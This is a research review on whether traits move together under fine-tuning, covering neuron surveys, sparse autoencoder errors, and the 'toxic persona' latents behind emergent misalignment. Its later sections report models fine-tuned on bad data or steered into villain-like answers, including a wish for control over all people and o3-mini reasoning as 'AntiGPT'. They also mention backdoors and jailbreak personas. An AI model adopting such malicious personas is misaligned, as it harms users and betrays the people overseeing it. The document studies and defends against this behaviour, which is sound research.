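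To count each neuron's functions, Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later neurons it affected, then grouped the activations into "modes" by these connections. A neuron that responds to two kinds of text for the same reason, and with the same effect, would have one mode even if the texts looked different. Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for tornadoes. The researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

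They also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. Given only this description, a judge model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a harder test, they removed a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones that the judge had simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could in principle undo. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

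The simulation result is the most convincing of these, because a vague description would not reproduce a neuron's behaviour token by token. The 95% comes from a less demanding test, since a judge can easily distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random passage but might struggle to distinguish it from one about Utah. Correlated traits require this kind of fine distinction, such as whether a neuron responds to insecure code in particular or to anything harmful.

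### What neurons write

Most surveys describe a neuron by the text that activates it. But a trait appears in what a model writes, so a neuron's output to the residual stream may matter more. Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, examined neurons' outputs.

They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, had introduced a few months earlier. As Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains it, the researcher nudges the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and records how the final layer responds. Averaging the responses over many positions and prompts gives a matrix $J_\ell$, which describes the layer's typical influence on the output. A second matrix, $U$, which is part of the model itself, converts the final vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary. If a neuron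 has output vector $w$ and activation $a$, it changes the token scores by roughly

$$a\,U J_\ell\, w.$$

Only $a$ varies between texts, so the neuron always pushes the same list of tokens up or down. A researcher can read the top of the list to see what the neuron contributes.

Whether a neuron counts as responding to unrelated things can depend on whether a survey looks at its inputs or its effect on the output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, is active for a prompt about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. A survey of inputs would probably call these unrelated, and the automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't explain the connection. In both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely, which fits both prompts because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John.

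Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers. The model usually used many neurons to recall a fact, they found, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to it.

The last finding makes it harder to explain a strong link between two particular traits with overloaded neurons. Suppose insecure coding depends on 1,000 neurons, and 1% of them also add some unrelated concept. If the pairings are arbitrary, fine-tuning that strengthens all 1,000 neurons will also strengthen about ten unrelated concepts, and there is no reason to expect all ten to involve malice. Malice would rise a lot only if many of the neurons also added it, and that pattern would not look accidental.

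The "John" neuron also shows that a neuron with one job can connect unrelated topics. If fine-tuning made it more active in general, the model might become more likely to write "John" in answers about both passwords and the Bible. The two topics share a variable inside the network only because answers about both sometimes use the same word. A survey that finds one job per neuron therefore doesn't rule out side effects between unrelated topics.

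Gurnee and colleagues designed the J-lens to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which they describe as a small privileged set on top of a much larger volume of automatic processing. A neuron might add "John" and also alter something in the automatic part that the lens doesn't detect, so the 1% figure covers only unrelated concepts that the lens can detect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) also report in *Circuits Updates* that some positions contribute very noisy gradients that corrupt the lens's average. They built an improved version that mostly discards the worst groups of activations.

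### How much the surveys leave out

The 2.9% result came from one model, so *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. The study kept the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed per token to stay within it.

The share of neurons needed for each token fell as models grew. In Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, it fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of dense models, as the table shows.

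| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Even the smallest share in Gemma 3 is well above the 7.8% that Tigges and colleagues kept. Part of the difference is that their figure excludes their model's shared expert, which runs on every token and which they left untouched. inneratom-ai calculates that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, and needs 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

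The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are, because an expert's neurons can respond only to the tokens the router sends it. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means, a simple clustering method, instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

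None of this shows that neurons do unrelated jobs, because a model could need 286,000 neurons for a token and each could still have one clear job. The objection is stronger against the hope of following a model's computation neuron by neuron. It is not decisive there either, since inneratom-ai also credits researchers at Transluce with showing in 2025 that circuits made of neurons can be sparse and faithful to the model.

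### Weak activations and the meaning of "one job"

Weak activations matter more than strong ones for correlated traits. In theory, accidental overlap should produce many faint leaks and few strong ones, so a survey of strong activations would miss most of them. Average loss might not reveal them either, because it covers all kinds of text, and a behaviour that appears in a small fraction of answers could change a lot without moving the average much.

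Cammarata acknowledges that his percentages depend on how weak an activation he counts. In the cases he describes, the weak activations are related to the strong ones. A neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. Counting only strong activations, he found that about 97% of the neurons he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, though he notes that these samples were fairly small.

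The effects of weak activations could add up across hundreds of thousands of neurons, but only if they push in the same direction. Suppose 286,000 neurons each change the reading for malice by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$. If the signs are random, the changes mostly cancel and the total is typically around $\sqrt{286{,}000}\,\varepsilon$, or about 535$\varepsilon$. If the signs are all the same, the total is 286,000$\varepsilon$. There is no obvious reason why training on insecure code would push the reading for malice in a consistent direction unless the network already connects the two. Overloading could therefore cause small side effects through weak activations, but they are unlikely to produce a large and consistent one.

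Tigges and colleagues recognise that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept. Cammarata gives the example of closely related idioms in two languages, which could count as one concept or two. He considers such cases unimportant and says it is better to ask why things share a neuron.

When traits are correlated, the interpretation of a neuron can depend on the label an observer chooses. For example, a neuron might respond both to hidden security holes and to advice about poisoning a spouse. An observer could list these as two unrelated jobs, which would support overloading, or call them both "covert harm", which would support a shared concept. A better test is to write the description first and then check whether it predicts the neuron's response to new examples, such as a forged medical record. The broad label is justified if the neuron responds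 to covert harm of every kind, but if it responds only to the two original topics, the label merely summarizes a mixture.

Researchers at Anthropic also disagree with each other. In August 2026, Turner and colleagues still described neurons as polysemantic, on the grounds that each activation contributes to several features of the computation in ways that depend on context. Three months later, Shone and Dunlap reported that neurons rarely add two unrelated concepts at once. Both can be right, since the "John" neuron adds one word, and that word contributes to different computations in different contexts.

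The results of a survey also depend on the texts it uses. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that an explanation of a neuron should hold in unfamiliar situations, because interpretability research is supposed to anticipate unexpected behaviour. The post proposes tests on gibberish, on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, on system prompts, and on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For example, a neuron that seems to have one function in ordinary text might do something else in a model that has begun to give harmful advice because of emergent misalignment.

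### Neurons in models with changed traits

A few studies look directly at neurons connected with traits. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original, using models with emergent misalignment and models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular cue sets off. They also examined subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though that output seems unrelated to the trait.

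They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had from pre-training. The comparison also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in the fine-tuned models. The reuse agrees with the persona account of emergent misalignment, but overloading also predicts it, since training a neuron for one function can only affect a second if the neuron already has one. The two explanations differ over which functions the neurons had. If the neurons that change most in an insecure-code model already contributed to villainous speech in the original, that would favour a shared concept, whereas a set of coding neurons with assorted other functions would favour overloading.

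Shone and Dunlap also steered models with the output vectors of individual neurons, which worked about as well as vectors made with trained methods. A single neuron's output can therefore have a broad effect on behaviour, at least when a researcher adds it.

The *Neuron Persona Library* tested each of the 442,368 MLP neurons in Qwen3-8B by asking the model "Who are you?" twice, once with the neuron's output vector added and once with it subtracted. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. In one reply, it said it was a smallpox virus. Another language model labelled the replies, and no human has checked the labels. When 580 clear personas were rerun under slightly different computing conditions, 536 reproduced.

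Each push is between 0.5 and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream at that layer, which is so large that the experiment reveals little about what the neuron does in normal use. It does show that thousands of different vectors can make the model depart from its usual character. A change of persona after fine-tuning is therefore weak evidence that the fine-tuning acted on a single persona feature. Repeating the experiment with random vectors of the same length would help to show how much of the effect depends on the neurons themselves.

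The closest neuron-level case of two linked traits is safety and helpfulness, which often trade off against each other. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) located the neurons most important for safety by contrasting activations while models generated text. It then tested them with activation patching, which replaces a neuron's activation with one from elsewhere to see how the behaviour changes. About 5% of neurons were safety neurons.

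Many of the neurons that mattered for safety also mattered for helpfulness, while other abilities, such as reasoning, relied on different neurons. When the researchers activated the shared neurons in the pattern that suited helpfulness, the model became less safe, and the pattern that suited safety made it less helpful. They conclude that the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that can come with safety training, arises because the two traits depend on different activation patterns in the same neurons.

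This result looks like overloading, and it is evidence that two traits can move together because they share neurons. But safety and helpfulness are related, since both depend on whether the model complies with a request. A neuron that only encouraged refusal would raise the safety score and lower the helpfulness score, and patching it would give the same result. To tell overloading from a shared concept, researchers would need to know what the shared neurons output, and whether they still affect helpfulness on harmless requests that no model would refuse.

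### From neurons to the residual stream

Even if almost every neuron represents only one feature, features can still interfere in the residual stream, after the neurons' outputs are added to it. Linsefors argues that interference should be expected there. She gives four reasons to think that a typical well-trained transformer near its full capacity compresses features in the residual stream, by using almost perpendicular directions, but not in its MLP neurons.

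One problem with using superposition throughout a network is that each layer would receive inputs full of interference and add more. Linsefors bases this argument partly on her work with toy models of computation. A network could use some of its neurons to cancel the errors, as one of the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues did, but she thinks the drawbacks probably outweigh the benefits.

The residual stream also needs much more compression. In Qwen3-8B, for example, 442,368 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 108 neurons per dimension. At most 4,096 of their output vectors can be perpendicular to one another, so most must overlap with others, even if each neuron responds to only one concept.

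Her remaining reason comes from a method that splits a network's weights into simpler components. The method found fewer active components in the MLP layers than there are neurons. If the layers were performing more computations than they have neurons, one would expect it to find more components than neurons. This argument depends on the method's accuracy, and the method might miss some components or merge them.

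Language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons, a difficulty Linsefors herself raises. Shone and Dunlap's results suggest one answer. If each fact depends on a combination of neurons with related meanings, the same neuron can take part in many facts, as the "John" neuron does. Even a modest number of neurons can form a vast number of combinations, so the network can store all those facts without giving any neuron an arbitrary mixture of roles.

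If Linsefors is right, traits could move together even in a model where each neuron responds to only one concept, because the output vector of a neuron for insecure code might overlap with the direction for malice. Researchers have to measure the directions to find out whether such overlaps are large enough to have this effect.

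## Testing decomposition tools where the true features are known

To measure a model's feature directions, researchers must first find them, usually with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If SAEs tend to merge separate features or split a shared one, their results could favour the wrong explanation of correlated traits. To check for these errors, researchers test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they have chosen themselves.

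### Scores on synthetic activations

An SAE's encoder gives each latent a strength $z_i$, which is usually zero, and its decoder uses these strengths to turn the activation vector $a$ into a reconstruction $\hat a$. The standard training loss is

$$\|a-\hat a\|^2+\lambda\sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that favours few active latents and small activations. Some newer designs replace the penalty with a limit on the number of active latents. The loss does not measure whether the latents match the network's own features.

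Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) measure this directly in *SynthSAEBench*, using a synthetic model with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. Most features form trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can be active only when a general one such as "dog" is. The features are also weakly correlated in other ways.

Each latent's F1 score combines how often the latent is right when it is active with how many of the feature's appearances it catches. The best SAE design reached about 0.88 out of a perfect 1, while simple classifiers trained on labelled examples, known as probes, averaged 0.974. The activations therefore contained information that the SAEs failed to separate fully. Stronger correlations between features slightly lowered F1 but improved reconstruction, so good reconstruction is an especially poor guide to how well an SAE has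 separated correlated traits.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran a more crowded test, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. Each SAE had as many latents as there were features. When all features were equally common, the TopK design, which fixes the number of active latents for each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. The other three designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them the most common features. A trait that rarely appears in ordinary text, such as a wish to poison someone, could easily have no latent of its own.

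Chanin and Garriga-Alonso build their synthetic models by starting from random directions and spreading them apart, so correlated features do not lie especially close together. Correlated features often did lie close together in the bag-of-words networks of Prieto and colleagues. The benchmark scores therefore don't show how well an SAE would separate two traits whose directions overlap because the traits occur in the same texts.

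### Hedging makes separate traits look shared

Suppose a network has perpendicular features for cruelty and sabotage, but the SAE has only one latent to represent both. Cruelty appears alone in 30% of inputs and together with sabotage in another 10%, and sabotage never appears alone. If the latent points along cruelty, it perfectly reconstructs the inputs with cruelty alone but misses the sabotage in the inputs with both, so the average squared error is 0.1.

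The SAE can do better by turning the latent towards sabotage by an angle $\theta$. If the same direction serves for encoding and decoding, the average error becomes

$$0.3\sin^2\theta+0.1(1-\sin 2\theta).$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.07 at about 17 degrees. At that angle, the latent contains about 0.3 units of sabotage for each unit of cruelty. A researcher who steered with this "cruelty" latent would also increase sabotage, even though the network stores the two separately.

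Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, analyse this case with the same probabilities and call the effect hedging. Reconstruction error causes it, and adding a sparsity penalty did not change the best direction. They also trained SAEs on features that could each appear alone but tended to appear together. A weak sparsity penalty left some of the second feature in the latent, while a strong one removed it. When the features tended to avoid each other, the latent included a negative amount of the second feature, and a stronger penalty did not help. In a trait study, this would make one trait appear to suppress the other.

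With a second latent, the SAE learned both of these merely correlated features perfectly. The problem comes from having too few latents, and SAEs for large language models are unlikely to have one for every feature.

To look for hedging in real models, they added 64 latents to trained SAEs and continued training. If an old latent had included part of a feature that lacked its own latent, it should lose that part once a new latent represents the feature. In SAEs for Google's Gemma-2-2B, the old latents moved along the new latents' directions more than chance would predict. The effect shrank greatly as the dictionaries grew, but it remained at 65,536 latents, the largest size they tried. In one case, the new latent represented style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most along the new latent's direction represented "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link to style sheets.

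### Absorption hides a shared concept

The sparsity penalty produces a different error, which *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) illustrates with spelling. The word "short" always starts with S. An easily interpretable SAE would activate one latent for the word and another for "starts with S". But the SAE can activate one latent instead of two by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and switching off the general "starts with S" latent for that word.

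If $g$ is the general feature and $s$ the specific one, with perpendicular directions of length 1, absorption can be any amount $\delta$ between 0 and 1. The general latent reads $g-\delta s$ from the input and writes $g$, while the specific latent reads $s$ and writes $s+\delta g$. When both features are present, the latents have strengths $1-\delta$ and 1, so the reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)g+(s+\delta g)=g+s.$$

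The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, but the total strength falls from 2 to 1 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. If the general feature appears in 25% of inputs and the specific one in 5%, full absorption cuts the average total strength from 0.30 to 0.25, so training favours absorption.

The same thing happened in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. Its "starts with S" latent did not activate on "short", although a probe could detect the property there, but a "short" latent did. Removing the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter far more than removing any other latent did. When the researchers first took the "starts with S" direction out of the "short" latent, removing what was left had no significant effect. The model was still using the general property, but the SAE represented it as part of a more specific latent.

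This could lead a researcher studying traits to reject a shared concept that exists. Suppose a model represents malice whenever it plants a security hole. The SAE might have a latent for planted security holes that includes the malice direction, and a general malice latent that does not activate on insecure code. A researcher who checked only which latents were active would conclude that the insecure code was unrelated to malice. The general latent can weaken even if the specific feature sometimes occurs without the general one. In a toy test where the two came together 95% of the time that the specific feature was present, the general latent fell from 1.00 to 0.67 when both were present.

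The decoder directions can still reveal the connection. If two specific latents have fully absorbed the same general feature, their directions are $s_1+g$ and $s_2+g$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.5 even when $s_1$ and $s_2$ are perpendicular. Steering with either one would add $g$, so both latents could affect the same trait even if they are never active together.

| | Hedging | Absorption |
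|---|---|---|
| Cause | Reconstruction error, with too few latents | Sparsity penalty |
| Features affected | Correlated features | A specific feature that always or nearly always comes with a general one |
| Wider dictionary | Less hedging | More absorption |
| Encoder and decoder | Both mix in the second feature | They change in different ways |
| Likely error about traits | Separate traits look shared | A shared concept looks absent |

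Matryoshka SAEs, the best design on SynthSAEBench, reduce absorption by requiring small groups of latents to reconstruct the activations on their own. But each small group acts as a narrow SAE, so it hedges more. *Feature Hedging* shows that weighting the groups differently can balance absorption and hedging almost perfectly in one toy network. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weighting removed both errors completely.

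### Why a bigger dictionary is not enough

Making the dictionary bigger also changes what its entries mean. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs of different sizes approach one complete list of basic features. They moved latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Some transferred latents reduced the error, so the smaller SAEs had been missing information. Others mostly repeated what the smaller SAE already represented, and some of those resembled several of its latents at once.

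A network with separate features for three colours and three shapes shows why this happens. A small SAE can use six latents and activate two of them for a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, and activate only the "blue square" latent. The sparsity penalty favours the nine latents, although the network has no separate features for the combinations.

To see whether real latents combine features in this way, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a 49,152-latent SAE for GPT-2. The second SAE split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people and Germany. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions.

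Combined latents are a problem for the shared-concept explanation because a "malicious programmer" latent might represent one concept that the network uses, or it might combine separate features for malice and programming. The persona latent that Wang and colleagues found could also combine separate features, however large their dictionary was.

### Results from random networks

An SAE can also produce sensible-looking latents from a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open language models, and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote a description of each latent, and the researchers tested how well the description predicted when the latent was active. In many settings, especially with larger models, the scores for trained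 and random networks were similar.

Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those from trained networks responded to a wider range, particularly in later layers. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or strengthen.

A latent for a single word can link two traits by accident. The word "kill" appears both in threats and in a common command for stopping a program, so a latent for it would respond to violent text and to some code, even in a random network. The latent's description could be accurate without revealing anything the model had learned about malice.

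Korznikov and colleagues ran a related check on trained language models, but randomised parts of the SAE instead. One version fixed the decoder directions at random values, another required them to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, and a third fixed the encoder. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on targeted edits to the model's behaviour, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.90 and 0.72. Even a successful edit is therefore weak evidence that a latent is one of the network's own features.

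### Splitting the weights instead

SAEs split up activations, so they describe what a network represents but not how it computes it. Shi and colleagues also cover parameter decomposition, the kind of method Linsefors drew on, which splits up the trained weights instead. In a simple form, a weight matrix $W$ becomes

$$W=\sum_k u_k v_k^\top,$$

where component $k$ measures how much of the input lies along $v_k$ and writes that amount along $u_k$. The hope is that only a few components matter for any one input.

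The toy autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues shows what a correct decomposition looks like. When it packs five features into two dimensions, its encoder is a matrix with two rows and five columns. The natural decomposition has five components, one for each feature. The matrix can also be written as the sum of two components, but these would mix the features. A useful method has to select the five-component version based on the fact that most inputs need only one or two of those components.

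For correlated traits, the components could provide more direct evidence than a list of latents. If removing one component weakened both insecure coding and malicious advice, both behaviours would depend on the same part of the computation. That part might be too general to count as a shared concept, for example if it were needed to write any answer, so researchers would also have to check that removing it left unrelated abilities intact. The components could also be wrong, since a method that rewards using few of them may merge computations that usually occur together.

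### Checks for a trait study

Researchers who use SAEs to explain correlated traits should train dictionaries of several widths, as Leask and colleagues recommend for SAE work generally. If a latent links two traits in a narrow dictionary but splits into two latents in a wider one, hedging is a likely cause. If a general latent stops activating on one trait as the dictionary grows, the researchers should suspect absorption. They can then train a probe for the general concept on labelled text and test whether the more specific latents contain the probe's direction.

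Each width also needs several random seeds. Korznikov and colleagues cite reports that SAEs are sensitive to their starting weights. Since the language model stays the same across runs, a latent that appears in only one is weak evidence for a variable inside the model. Even a latent that appears in every run could be an artefact, because training rewards hedging and absorption each time.

The last check is to repeat the whole search on a copy of the network with random weights. If the search still finds a latent linking the two traits almost as well, the link probably comes from the wording of the test examples. The researchers could then rewrite the examples so that the traits no longer share obvious words, and see whether the link remains in the trained model.

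## The features found behind emergent misalignment

The most direct evidence that the traits in emergent misalignment share a concept comes from SAE latents, although these can mislead. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o's latents before and after fine-tuning on bad data. They found a handful that could make the original model malicious or make the fine-tuned models behave better.

### The search in GPT-4o

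They trained their SAE on GPT-4o's base model, which had only gone through pre-training, because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form at that stage. They then applied the SAE to the chat model and to nine copies of that model fine-tuned on insecure code or obviously wrong advice.

The researchers ran all the models on the same 44 prompts, such as a request for ten ways to make money quickly. For each latent, they averaged the activation over the tokens and calculated how much fine-tuning had raised it. Out of 2.1 million latents, they kept the 1,000 with the largest increases.

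A latent's activation can rise without affecting behaviour, so they steered the original GPT-4o with each of the 1,000 latents, using a push 0.4 times the typical size of the activations in that layer. For the 40 latents that caused the most misalignment, they tried a range of strengths and used the strongest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. This gave them ten latents that made the original model misaligned. Steering the fine-tuned models in the opposite direction with the same latents reduced their misalignment.

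### The toxic persona

The latent with the strongest effect ranked tenth, and Wang and colleagues named it "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it activates most on quotes from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's examples include a captured German pilot joking about firing on a crowd in a market square and a man boasting about his four-step system for seducing women. In chats, it activates most on jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to play a character without rules. When a jailbreak is compared with a harmless prompt, the latent's peak activation is higher on the jailbreak about 96% of the time.

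Steering GPT-4o with this latent makes it answer like a comic-book villain. When a prompt offered it a single wish, its answer was unlimited control over the lives of all people. OpenAI notes that such answers are sometimes incoherent or end abruptly. Steering in the opposite direction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice, so this latent can't fully explain emergent misalignment.

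The latent's rise perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but that test is partly circular because nine of the misaligned models were used to produce the ranking. The latent's early rise is more impressive, because it was already noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared when bad data made up 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code.

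Wang and colleagues also tested whether activating the latent helps a model fit the bad data, by steering the original GPT-4o with it and measuring how well the model predicted each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Activating the latent is therefore a direct way for fine-tuning on bad advice to reduce the loss. An accidental overlap might produce the same result for one subject, but to explain all the results it would have to recur in subjects as different as medicine, law and car repair.

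The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers instead of examples to copy. When Wang and colleagues rewarded OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini for wrong or insecure answers, it became broadly misaligned. A score contains far less information than a written answer, so they suggest that training drew on a representation the model already had. In the reasoning it wrote before answering, the model sometimes referred to playing a "bad boy" or "AntiGPT".

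Reversing the misalignment took little training, even on an unrelated subject. After 35 steps of training on correct health advice, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers only 0.5% of the time. But the toxic persona latent did not return to its original level. After 180 steps of retraining on secure code, some behaviours not counted in the main score were still above their original levels.

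### The weakened assistant

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* examined the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activity fell most after training on bad advice. Several could restore good behaviour when researchers used them to steer the misaligned models. Many of these respond to advice, explanations or the answers in question-and-answer text.

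Steering with the latent whose activation fell most brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1% in every misaligned model, while steering with any of the other restoring latents made the answers less coherent. This latent is more active than any other on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in a chat, and it also responds slightly to the word "ChatGPT" in the instructions. OpenAI calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

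Many of the latents that best restored aligned behaviour did little to make the original model malicious when researchers steered against them. OpenAI concludes that the toxic persona latent drives misalignment while the assistant latents protect against it. If so, at least two variables are involved, and bad data changes both. The assistant latents are weaker evidence for a shared concept of malice, though, because restoring a model's usual manner could suppress almost any unusual behaviour, including behaviour caused by accidental overlap.

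### The same search in open models

Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, partially replicated the result in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice, looked at the 200 latents that best matched the change in activations just before the answer began, and picked ten per model that seemed relevant to misalignment.

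The latents selected in Llama and Qwen resemble those in GPT-4o. One in Llama responds to prompts that ask for an evil character with no safeguards, and one in Qwen responds to fictional villains such as Sauron. Another in Qwen responds to code that attacks websites, although the training data contained only medical advice. In the original result, training on insecure code led to other bad behaviour, so this latent suggests that the link between the two works in both directions.

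Removing the ten latents from one layer reduced misalignment significantly in each model but did not eliminate it. In Llama, the ten latents' activations also rose a surprising amount after training on good medical advice, though less than after bad advice. Some of the increase therefore comes from fine-tuning on medical text in general, so comparing only with the original model would overstate the effect of the bad advice.

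Vetter and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same subject. In each of four open models, they chose about 30 latents whose descriptions suggested harmful personas, manipulation, sarcasm or similar things. About 20% of these latents caused misalignment when used for steering. For each model, the table compares the effect of steering with the strongest latent to the effect of fine-tuning on bad medical advice.

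| Model | Strongest latent, as Vetter and colleagues label it | Misaligned answers when steered | Misaligned answers after bad medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Harmful jailbreak persona | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prescriptive gender morality | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Propagandistic praise | 24.6% | 22.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Machiavellian strategist | 16.3% | 20.7% |

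A single direction can therefore cause about as much misalignment as fine-tuning, and in Gemma 3 one caused far more. But only Gemma 3's strongest latent closely resembles the toxic persona in GPT-4o. The other latents are narrower, and the three strongest in Gemma 2 each produced a different kind of bad answer to the same prompt.

Strong steering can make a model act out of character whatever the direction means, as the *Neuron Persona Library* showed for thousands of neurons. Vetter and colleagues tested for this in three of the models by steering with 50 latents chosen at random from the 200 that had risen most. They found that the content of the latent clearly matters. At their best strengths, the random latents gave misaligned answers 0.06% to 0.20% of the time on average, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the latents chosen by meaning.

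### Most of what changes is something else

The persona latents are a small part of what fine-tuning changes. Vetter and colleagues found that only 7% to 27% of latents changed their average activation, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. The change may be broader than these percentages suggest, because a latent that never activates on the 44 test prompts can't show a change. Even 7% of their smaller dictionaries is about 9,000 latents. They classified the 200 latents whose activation rose most and the 200 whose activation fell most. Most of these had no obvious connection to alignment and responded to particular tokens, the layout of the prompt or the structure of a conversation.

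We would expect this if training on bad data disturbed many unrelated features, but it is not strong evidence for overloading. Each model had only one training run per dataset, so some of the differences between a misaligned model and its well-behaved counterpart could be ordinary variation between runs. The random latents also show that most of these changes do little on their own, though they could still matter in combination, which steering with one latent at a time can't reveal.

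The size of a latent's change did not predict its effect on behaviour either. A researcher who only compared activations would therefore have a long list of latents and no way to tell which ones affected behaviour.

To look for the kind of text that could have produced the persona latents, Vetter and colleagues then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated the 23 latents that caused misalignment. The top documents often featured villains, domination or abuse, though latents for sarcasm were activated by mocking text on all sorts of subjects. Because the models' training data is not public, the ranking shows which text activates the latents but cannot establish which text produced them.

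Fine-tuning each model on the 1,000 top documents for a latent made that latent more active in 21 of 23 cases. But the models did not become coherently misaligned, and often produced text that looked like a web page. Rewriting the documents as tidy answers to questions made little difference. The highest misalignment rate was 4.6%, in a model that gave incoherent answers 32% of the time.

Fine-tuning worked better on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents only as inspiration. Gemma 3 then remained mostly coherent and gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, compared with 4.0% when the inspiration came from random documents. Raising a persona latent as much as these documents did therefore isn't enough. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing persona to the assistant's role, and that question-and-answer text does this more efficiently.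 This would also explain why the assistant latents matter.

### Blocking the latents during training

If the persona latents cause misalignment, stopping them from rising during fine-tuning should prevent it. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tested this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a search like Wang and colleagues' to find 20 latents that control misalignment in a model trained on bad financial advice. They then started again from the original model and added a penalty to the training loss. For latents that rise with misalignment, the total is

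$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_k \mathrm{ReLU}\big(z_k - z_k^{\text{orig}}\big)^2,$$

averaged over the tokens of the training answers. Here $z_k$ is the activation of latent $k$ in the model during training, and $z_k^{\text{orig}}$ is its activation in the original model on the same text. The ReLU makes the penalty zero unless the latent rises above its original level. Latents that fall with misalignment have the same penalty with the sign reversed. The number $\lambda$ sets its strength.

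Ordinary fine-tuning produced misaligned answers 40% of the time on prompts not used to choose the latents. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ the rate fell to 21%, and with $\lambda = 100{,}000$ it fell to 2.8%, although 12% of answers were then incoherent. Freezing the layers after the blocked one avoided most of the incoherence and still reduced misalignment from 38% to 3%.

Blocking the same 20 latents also reduced misalignment from other kinds of bad data. Averaged over six subjects, misalignment fell by 93%, while incoherence rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%. Blocking random latents reduced misalignment much less.

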